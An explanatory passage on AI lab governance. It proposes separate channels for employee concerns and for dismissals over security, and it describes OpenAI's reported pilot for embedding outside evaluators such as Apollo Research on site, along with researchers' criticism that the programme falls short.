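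Separate teams should handle employees' concerns about a model and their reports about recruiters, and neither team should be able to dismiss an employee by itself. When a lab dismisses someone for a security violation, it can give them the reasons in writing and let an independent reviewer see the evidence. The reviewer could publish a conclusion without revealing the lab's secrets. These steps would slow dismissals, so the lab would still need the power to suspend an employee's access immediately.

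On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot programme that admits staff from the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and dispute resolution. Because the visiting staff work on site, fewer confidential files have to leave the company. Employees also know which outsiders they may talk to.

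Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This makes it harder for a lab to secretly restrict evaluators in the name of security. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Employees with concerns outside the assessors' agreed scope would also still need another safe way to raise them.
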